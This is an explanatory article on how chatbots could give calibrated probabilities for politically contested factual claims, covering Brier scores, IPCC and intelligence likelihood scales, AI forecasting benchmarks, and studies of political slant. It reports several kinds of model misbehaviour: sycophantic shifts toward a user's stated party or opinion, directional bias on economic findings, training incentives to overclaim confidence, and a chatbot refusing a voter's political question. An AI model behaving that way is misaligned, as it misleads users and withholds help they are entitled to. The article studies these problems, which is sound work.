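# Calibrated probability statements on politically disputed empirical claims

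## What it means to put a probability on a disputed political claim

A probability statement attaches a number to a factual claim, such as "70% likely". The statement is calibrated if its source's numbers match the record, so that about 70% of the claims the source rates at 70% prove true. Weather forecasters publish such statements every day. AI chatbots could do the same for contested empirical claims, which are factual claims that evidence bears on but political camps disagree about, such as claims about whether a policy leads to job losses or how a pandemic began.

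Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Did the minimum wage rise cost jobs?" It could refuse to discuss the matter. It could hedge in words, replying that economists disagree and that the studies point both ways. It could give a single figure, say 35%. Or it could give a range with reasons: somewhere between 20% and 45%, because comparisons with neighbouring regions show small effects, though few of them cover rural employers. (The figures are invented.)

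NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) includes a real refusal. A West Virginia voter reminds ChatGPT that it once answered his attempt to talk politics with "I can't help you with that." A refusal can't turn out wrong, and neither can the hedge, which is consistent with both large job losses and none. Readers can later score the single figure against the outcome. The range with reasons gives them more to argue with, but it is harder to score because it has no single value to compare with the outcome.

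Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics depend on the survey question. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the chatbot users among them, 32% had asked about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Yet only 9% of respondents picked chatbots from a list of their sources of political information. In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen report that 20.3% used chatbots as a source in a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults, though the sample was of a different kind. The most common political use they found was checking facts. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026)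 reports a lower figure for the United States, where 8% of adults were using chatbots for information on the midterms. Of those users, 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere. People who use chatbots for politics are a minority, but much of what they ask is whether a political claim is true.

### What the number describes

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 100%. Bets give it an exact meaning. Someone whose credence is 35% that the wage rise cost jobs would be indifferent between winning a prize if it did and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn in which 35 of the 100 balls are red turns out to be red. Credence in a claim and credence in its denial add up to 100%, so the same person has a credence of 65% that the rise cost no jobs.

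A probability of 35% describes the speaker's information about the wage rise, which has already happened and either cost jobs or didn't. People with different information can correctly give different probabilities for the same claim. If a playing card lies face down on a table, a player who hasn't looked should give 25% to its being a heart, while a dealer who has peeked should give 0 or 100%. A chatbot's information is its training text plus whatever it looks up.

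A causal claim works the same way, except that it depends on an outcome nobody observes. The claim that the rise reduced employment means that employment was lower than it would have been without the rise. Places that left their minimum wage unchanged provide indirect evidence of what would have happened, and a credence expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

Such numbers have official precedent. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the language of uncertainty for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Under this guidance, authors may assign a likelihood to a single event, an observed trend or a projection, based on statistical analysis or expert judgment.

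### Which part of a political question can carry a number

"Was the minimum wage rise a good idea?" is partly a question about what happened to employment, hours, pay and prices, and partly a question about values, such as how many workers must get a raise to make up for one who loses a job. Evidence can't make an answer to the values question true or false, so we can assign probabilities only to answers to the empirical one. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still vote differently on the policy.

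Ordinary wording often mixes factual claims with value judgments. Whether a minimum wage increase "hurt workers", for example, depends partly on how you weigh one worker's pay against another's job. A chatbot that put 35% on that claim would be presenting a value judgment as a measurement. It would have to break the claim into separate ones about jobs, hours and earnings before assigning probabilities.

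American intelligence agencies have a similar division of labour. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203, forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgments. *IC Analytic Standards*, a public U.S. Intelligence Community page about the directive, adds that the agencies make no policy recommendations.

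Even the purely empirical question is too vague to carry a number as it stands. Which rise, which jobs, by when, and compared with what? Suppose a state raised its minimum wage from $12 to $15 on a known date. The following claims are all fair readings of "the rise cost jobs", and one person with one body of evidence could hold very different credences in them (the percentages are again invented):

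- At least one employer cut a job because of the rise: 99%.
- Total employment two years later was lower than it would have been without the rise: 50%.
- Employment among workers under 25 was at least 1% lower than it would have been: 35%.
- Employment among workers under 25 was at least 5% lower than it would have been: 5%.

A critic of the policy who thinks the answer is obviously yes may have the first claim in mind, and a supporter who thinks it is obviously no may have the last. Once they agree on which claim they are judging, some of their disagreement disappears, and evidence can address the rest. ODNI similarly tells analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, reasoning that clear meaning lets people check a judgment afterwards. But a very narrow claim may no longer address what the user wanted to know. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for findings general enough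 to reflect the evidence without losing their substance.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. To check it, an evaluator gathers all the claims to which a model gave a probability of about 70%, counts how many proved true, and does the same at 10%, 20% and so on. The evaluator can learn almost nothing from a single claim, because even a well-calibrated model's 70% claims should turn out false about three times in ten.

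A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims from political speeches are true. A model that gives every claim a 40% probability is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the claims are true. But it only restates the base rate, the frequency of true claims in the collection, so it doesn't help a user judge any particular claim. A second model gives 85% to 400 of the claims, of which 340 are true, and 10% to the other 600, of which 60 are true. It is just as well calibrated, and its probabilities also help the user distinguish claims that are probably true from those that are probably false.

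Pooled figures can also hide a political slant. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 200 claims, half favourable to the left and half to the right, and 160 prove true. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but if 70 of the claims favourable to the left were true and 90 of those favourable to the right, it overrated the first group and underrated the second. This is directional error, in which probabilities are too high for claims that favour one side and too low for claims that favour the other. Evaluators can detect it only if they compute calibration separately for each side's claims and hold both to the same standard.

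### The Brier score

The Brier score puts calibration and informativeness into one figure. For each claim, take the stated probability *p* as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if false), and square the difference. The score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. Here is a model's record on three invented claims about the coming year:

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
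|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in the state will stay below 5% | 0.9 | true (1) | 0.01 |
| Recorded burglaries will fall | 0.7 | false (0) | 0.49 |
| Asylum applications will rise by more than 10% | 0.2 | false (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Nearly all of the model's penalty comes from the burglary claim, because squaring makes a large miss count much more than a small one. On the 1,000 speeches, the model that always answers 40% scores 0.24 and the model that sorts the claims scores 0.105, so the Brier score distinguishes two models that the calibration check could not.

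Its other merit is that it gives a forecaster no reason to misreport. Suppose the forecaster's real credence in a claim is *q*, and the forecaster states *p*. With probability *q* the claim proves true and the penalty is (1 − *p*)²; with probability 1 − *q* it proves false and the penalty is *p*². The expected score is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states. The squared term is zero, its minimum, when *p* equals *q*. If the forecaster's credence is 70%, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating a diplomatic 50% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, as does exaggerating to 90%. A scoring rule is called proper when forecasters can optimise their expected score only by reporting the credence they actually hold.

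Some plausible alternatives do not reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and the outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed a claim was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Developers who trained or graded a model on that score would reward it for overclaiming. All of these scores also require a known outcome, but many political claims take a long time to resolve or never do.

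### Probability and confidence in the evidence

Confidence in the evidence means how much good evidence supports a probability, as distinct from how high the probability is. A credence of 50% that a fair coin will land heads rests on excellent information, and only evidence that the coin is bent would change it. A credence of 50% that a wage rise reduced employment may rest on two weak studies that contradict each other, and one good new study could move it to 20% or 80%.

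The IPCC and the American intelligence agencies both keep the two apart. Each has a scale of seven standard terms for likelihood.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
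| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas each intelligence band starts where the previous one ends. A claim at 60% is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate author, and members of the public read the words differently again. This is one reason for a chatbot to print the number itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a stated range such as 90–95% to a term from their table when the information allows it.

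The IPCC has a second scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and the same warning applies to a chatbot that answers 50% when it has little evidence. Authors may leave confidence unstated only when it is high or very high. By that convention, a "35%" about the minimum wage with no confidence level attached would imply strong evidence.

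ODNI likewise asks analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents sentences like "We have high confidence that this is unlikely", because a hurried reader may remember only the word "high".

The scales have been hard to keep separate in practice. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

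When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC guidance has authors say so and give no probability, whereas ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and relies on a separate statement of confidence to warn the reader. Voters, like the intelligence agencies' customers, have to act before the evidence is complete, which favours the ODNI approach. The IPCC's rule is safer if readers will remember the number and forget the warning. In either system, "agreement" has to mean agreement among those who have studied the evidence. If the research on a claim is robust and nearly unanimous, a bitter dispute between political parties is no reason to move the probability towards 50%.

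## How a language model produces a probability, and how accurate it is

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The model stores no labelled probability for a claim such as "the minimum wage rise cost jobs", so anyone who wants one has to derive it from what the model writes or from what it could have written instead.

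### Three ways to get a number

Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write. Suppose a developer asks whether the wage rise reduced employment, and the model puts 0.28 on "yes", 0.52 on "no" and the rest on other words. Dividing 0.28 by 0.80, the total for "yes" and "no", gives a 35% probability for "yes". This method needs only one run, but it measures the chance that the model writes a particular word, which depends on the question's phrasing as well as the evidence. If the model reasons in writing first, its reasoning may nearly determine the final word, so that "no" gets nearly 100% even if the argument is weak. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) add in *SciPredict* that token probabilities often fail to capture uncertainty about a whole claim, and that commercial interfaces typically don't provide them.

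The developer could instead ask the model to write out a percentage, which any chatbot can do for any claim. But the percentage is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it follows the rules of probability. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its negation. The two figures should add up to 100%, but those from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, were off by more than 10 points in 59 of 100 pairs. A narrower version of a claim should also get a lower probability than the original, but with GPT-4o it did so in only 66% of pairs.

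Those models are now old. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says current systems understand that probabilities add to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability. A developer can also rescale a model's probabilities to add to 100%, which makes them coherent but not necessarily accurate. For example, if a model gives 45% to a claim and 75% to its negation, dividing 45 by the total of 120 gives the claim a probability of 37.5%.

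Stated confidence can also fail to track accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues had models and human experts predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated. The experts were no better overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Readers of a chatbot's percentages need its stated confidence to track its accuracy in this way.

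Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count the answers. If 14 of 20 runs answer "no", the agreement is 70%. This measures how consistently the model picks an answer, which may have little to do with how probable the claim is. A model with a credence of 35% could sensibly answer "no" in all 20 runs, and a developer who read the share of "yes" answers as a probability would get 0%. An error learned from the training text also tends to recur in every run, so all the runs can agree on a wrong answer. Repeating one prompt also can't reveal shifts caused by the user's identity.

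The written percentage is the most natural number to publish for a contested claim because it is the only one of these that estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Whether readers should trust it depends on how developers train the model and how evaluators check it.

### What training does to calibration

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibrated predictions about text. If 80% of the articles about a policy assert that it cost jobs, the model minimises its penalty by giving that assertion a probability of 80%, whether or not the assertion is true.

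Later training rewards answers that human raters like or that pass an automatic check. Raters may prefer a confident answer to an honest one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and less so after it. An automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't help, because a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer and the stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

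Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, can correct this if the reward includes a proper scoring rule. Let *o* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let *p* be the stated confidence, and set the reward at *o* − (*p* − *o*)². If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

*q* − [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

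The last term disappears when *p* equals *q*, so the model scores highest on average by stating its real chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. The *q*² term rewards finding the answer most likely to be right. Without it, a model could write an obviously wrong answer, state a confidence of 0% and get a perfect score. That loophole doesn't exist when the task is only to put a probability on a given claim, so the Brier score with its sign reversed is enough.

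Training a model to give calibrated probabilities requires claims with known outcomes. Many claims about elections and inflation have them, but claims about how a minimum wage rise affects employment do not. A developer could use published estimates as the outcomes, but the model would then learn to predict what journals publish.

### How well models forecast events

The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasting questions whose answers later become known. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

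AI systems may have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy between the leading system, Cassi AI's, and superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data offer no good reason to think either is more accurate. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as economic statistics, on which AI systems had caught up in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on those questions too.

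Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. FRI warns that its statistical method for comparing the old human forecasts with the new AI ones becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

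Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. ForecastBench puts a recent price in the prompt for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) reanalysed 423,396 resolved forecasts in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. FRI's own baseline models provide stronger evidence, because they answered identical questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9. There is no market price for whether last year's minimum wage rise reduced employment, so a chatbot has to answer that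 question without the information that accounted for most of these models' gain over a constant 50%.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future compares such wins to exhibition results because the tournaments aren't strict head-to-head tests.

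Metaculus runs a stricter contest between a team of bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer contest, they led a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

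These leading systems do far more work than a chatbot giving a quick reply. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

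Some researchers have claimed superhuman forecasting based on backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those claims because information about the outcome can leak into the model's sources. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem when their questions are about future events.

### Why that record may not carry over to causes

A forecaster who gets elections wrong finds out. Causal claims give neither people nor models that feedback, which is what teaches calibration.

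Many tournament questions are also less uncertain than political disputes. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within 5 points of 0 or 100%. A system can do well on those by recognising what is nearly settled. Contested causal claims often have probabilities in the middle of the scale, where recognising a consensus helps less and weighing evidence matters more.

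Conditional questions, such as "If a state raises its minimum wage, will employment be higher two years later?", are closer to causal questions than ordinary forecasting questions are. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of conversations with FRI researchers, the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought that current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but had no firm measurement.

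Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead about causes. States may be more likely to raise the minimum wage when their economies are strong. Employment could then be likely to grow after an increase even if the increase itself slowed that growth. To isolate the effect, a forecaster has to compare states that are alike in every relevant way except the increase. An AI can work through far more combinations of circumstances than a person can (ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations). Astral Codex Ten mentions a company that tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works.

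FRI uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to supply the missing outcomes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, so every causal forecast has a true answer. Researchers can use the game to test whether a system confuses correlation with causation, but not whether it interprets the minimum wage literature fairly. Having models forecast treatment effects in real experiments comes closer to testing that.

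### Directional error that pooling hides

A good overall record can also conceal directional error, and the Brier score is little help in finding it. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of 200 political claims, of which 100 would please the left and 100 the right if true. Fifty of the left-friendly claims turn out to be true, and 70 of the right-friendly ones. (The figures are invented.)

| Claims | Stated probability | Share true | Error | Brier score |
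|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 left-friendly | 60% | 50% | 10 points too high | 0.26 |
| 100 right-friendly | 60% | 70% | 10 points too low | 0.22 |
| All 200 | 60% | 60% | none | 0.24 |

If the model had given 50% to the left-friendly claims and 70% to the right-friendly ones, its overall Brier score would have improved only from 0.24 to 0.23. A developer who trains or selects models on the overall score therefore has little incentive to remove the slant.

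The model in the example is wrong to give both sides' claims the same average probability, because one side's claims were true more often in this collection. A fair model would have given that side's claims a higher average probability. Evaluators who check the two sides separately also need enough claims. With 100 claims per side, the 20-point difference in truth rates is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25 per side, the same difference would be about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

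*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared the predictions of nine model configurations with five polls during the 2024 American presidential election. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, and their median prediction was 10 to 15 points above the poll average. Their errors on Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Internet access didn't reliably correct the slant. These are 2024 models, and they were estimating public opinion rather than the chance that a claim is true, but the errors on Harris show that models from different companies can all err in the same direction.

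### The slant in economic cause and effect

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for a slant on claims much closer to the minimum wage question. They began with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each consisting of a treatment, an outcome and the direction of the effect (an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed one). Without access to the results, four language models labelled the direction that a supporter of government intervention would expect and the direction that a supporter of free markets would expect, and a majority vote decided each label. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, which became the contested items.

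Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 items and accepted 93.6% and 98.35% of the labels. The models had already proposed these labels, which makes agreement easier than if the professors had labelled the items from scratch.

Lee and colleagues then gave 20 models the setting of each study and asked for the direction of the effect. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of the contested items, the interventionist side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. The table gives accuracy on each group. The last column is the share of errors that leaned interventionist minus the share that leaned towards the market.

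| Models | Accuracy, result fits intervention | Accuracy, result fits market | Gap in points | Lean of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
| 7 open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |
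| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result suited interventionists. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models larger than Claude Haiku 4.5. The average accuracy gap was widest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, and was only 1.0 point in trade.

Difficulty, at least as GPT-5-mini rates it, explains little of why the models predicted market-friendly findings less accurately. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each item's difficulty, then matched 352 items from each side by topic and difficulty. Matching reduced the average gap across all 20 models only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

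The accuracy gap still exaggerates the slant. The interventionist expectation was correct in 57.7% of the 878 items. A model that picked the interventionist answer at random 58% of the time would be right on 58% of the items that fit intervention and 42% of those that fit the market. It would show a 16-point gap with almost no directional error, and matching items for difficulty wouldn't remove that gap. When the real models picked one side's answer, they picked the interventionist one 59.5% of the time, close to the 57.7% in the published record.

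The lean of the errors is a better guide, because it would be about zero for that random model. On average, the closed models lean only slightly interventionist and the open ones more so, while Claude Opus 4.6 leans noticeably towards the market. Training appears to affect the lean. In Qwen 3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it rose from +1.9% to +16.9% after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

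All of these figures measure accuracy against published findings. Lee and colleagues chose leading journals because they review papers rigorously, but acknowledge that the literature may reflect which questions economists study and which results get published. If journals favour one kind of result, a model that predicted the real effects more accurately would score lower. The test also asked models for a direction without a probability, so the results can't show whether a model that chose wrongly was 51% or 99% sure.

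### When the evidence is missing or contradictory

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) examined how language models respond when the evidence they are given doesn't settle the question. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and supplied a passage of evidence with each question. In some versions, they removed the relevant passage, made it vague or added one that contradicted it. Three other language models graded the answers for faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and calibration, which here meant how well the certainty of the wording matched the evidence.

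In the German results, the models scored lowest on calibration, at 85%, and scored 98% on impartiality. Their average across calibration, faithfulness and impartiality fell from 97% with clear evidence to 86% when the evidence was absent, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. Lower calibration and faithfulness scores accounted for most of the drop when evidence was vague or contradictory. When the evidence was vague, the models passed the check for admitting its limits only 61% of the time. When passages about German parties contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash often adopted whichever came first, but this pattern didn't recur in the Dutch test.

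When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged the gap but then often answered from memory, and they lost marks for it even though 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. A model that wrote "the documents don't cover this, but I'd put 90% on the party being opposed" would lose marks in the same way, though it might be well calibrated over many such answers. The benchmark doesn't require numbers, and it covers party positions, which are easier to verify than the effects of policies. Its results are more relevant to the second half of a good answer, saying how much evidence supports the probability, which models that reliably avoid taking sides still often omit.

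## How wording and the user's politics change a model's probability

If a chatbot gives a 35% probability that a minimum wage rise reduced employment, it should give the same figure when the user calls the rise a "wage mandate", mentions voting Republican or asks in Spanish, because none of these is evidence about the rise's effect on employment. It should change the figure when it gets new evidence, such as a payroll study it hadn't seen. If the figure also changes with the user's wording, politics or language, two voters can ask about the same law and each conclude that the evidence supports their side.

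Some rewordings change the question, so anyone testing a model with reworded claims has to check the rewording first. "Did crime rise?" and "Did violent crime rise?" can have different true answers, and the phrase "job-killing wage mandate" asserts what is in dispute. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used a language model to check whether rewritten versions of 191,817 claims still asked the same yes-or-no question. The model passed 97.2% of the versions in an authoritative style but only 80.8% of those in a "consensus" style.

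Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what it infers the user believes or wants. It is difficult to measure because any shift justified by the user's evidence has to be subtracted. A user who writes "payroll records show restaurant jobs fell 4% after the rise" has supplied evidence, and a model would be wrong to ignore it. "I think it cost jobs" supplies very little evidence, unless the user is in a position to know, and "I'm a Republican" supplies none.

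### When the asker names a party

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses to political questionnaires from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the questions fixed and varied only the asker's stated identity. For questions from a Pew Research Center survey panel, they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered, so they could measure which party each model's answers were closer to. These are the results on the 500 questions that divided the parties most:

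| Asker's stated identity | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive cue raised it by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the statistical distance between the models' answers and each party's, and by that measure the answers moved about eight times as far right as left. When the asker claimed to be an academic auditing AI, the share changed by no more than 5 points, so the models were not simply reacting to any introduction.

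Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already assume the asker wants a left-coded answer. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the asker hoped to hear. The models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. If the explanation is right, a progressive cue adds little to that default assumption. But, as they acknowledge, a model's answer about what the asker wants may not reflect what drives its other answers.

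There is also a ceiling, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left and plenty to move right. Models that leaned further left at the start also moved further right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel interpret as a sign of accommodation rather than fixed ideology. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and the correlation would arise automatically if the cue brought them all to roughly the same place. The ceiling and the expected answer could both contribute, and the experiment doesn't show how much each does. Some models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer.

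These are mostly questions of opinion, and the models chose options instead of stating probabilities, so a 62-point fall in the share of Democratic-leaning answers doesn't show that a model's probability for any claim changed by 62 points. A model could give conservatives the answers they prefer on immigration policy and still give everyone the same probability that immigration lowers wages.

### Identity, opinion and loaded terms

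A user's party and a user's opinion can have quite different effects. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues had 13 models comment on short news items about policy. In one condition, the prompt included a profile of the user, drawn from Pew's nine types of American voter. In another, the user revealed no identity but argued for one side, using only facts already in the news item. Three other models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

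All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's profile, even though the user had expressed no view. The models that moved most with the profile tended to move least when the user stated an opinion. Kimi K2.5's scores differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning profiles, but a stated opinion moved them 5.2 points in the opposite direction. Llama-3.3-70B moved 4.6 points with the profile and 10.3 with a stated opinion. A test that only has users state opinions would therefore miss Kimi K2.5's shift with the profile.

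The profile's effect may also be harder for a user to notice. The scoring models flagged 9% of ordinary comments for leaving out one side's facts, compared with 20% when the prompt included a profile and 28% when it included an opinion. The set-up probably exaggerates the effect, because each model was told in the prompt that it was writing an analysis for the person described.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested wording as well as identity, using ten models and ten political topics. Swapping terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions changed answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs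 on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%.

Political premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points, but it is harder to interpret. One prompt might stress the pressure immigration puts on public services while its counterpart stresses immigration's contribution to growth, and a model can agree with both without contradicting itself. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also acknowledge that their swapped terms aren't strict synonyms.

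Their results complicate Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models move mainly to the right. Compared with neutral survey questions, terms and premises from the side that liberal users' profiles also favoured moved answers by 0.74 points, while those from the other side moved them by only 0.23. Törnberg and Schimmel's finding may depend on the questions and cues they used.

Translation comes closer to a pure change of wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's official texts in four languages. Consistency across the languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4. These were also votes rather than probabilities, but the range suggests that instability depends on the model and that developers can largely avoid it.

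### The few tests on factual claims

The most direct test would ask a model for a numerical credence on a contested factual claim, then ask again after the user names a party. Few researchers, if any, have published such a test. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) come closest in *Pander Score*. They wrote 349 propositions, including one that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by a stated amount. For each, they generated 32 prompts ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed any that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated the credence implied by each prompt and each reply.

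The Pander Score measures how far the probability implied by a model's reply moves when the user's credence does. Both changes are in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a scale on which going from 95% to 99% is a much larger change than going from 50% to 55%. A score of 28 means that the reply's probability moves 28% as far as the user's. For example, if a model with that score implied 40% to a user who sounded 20% sure of a claim, it would imply about 59% to one who sounded 80% sure.

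Among the leading models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28 in conversation and Claude Fable 5 scored about zero. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 rising to 19. A chatbot that resists a user's opinion in discussion may still adopt it when asked to write a leaflet. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because two models wrote the prompts, and every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's conversational prompts than on the other's. The test varied users' belief in the claim rather than their political party.

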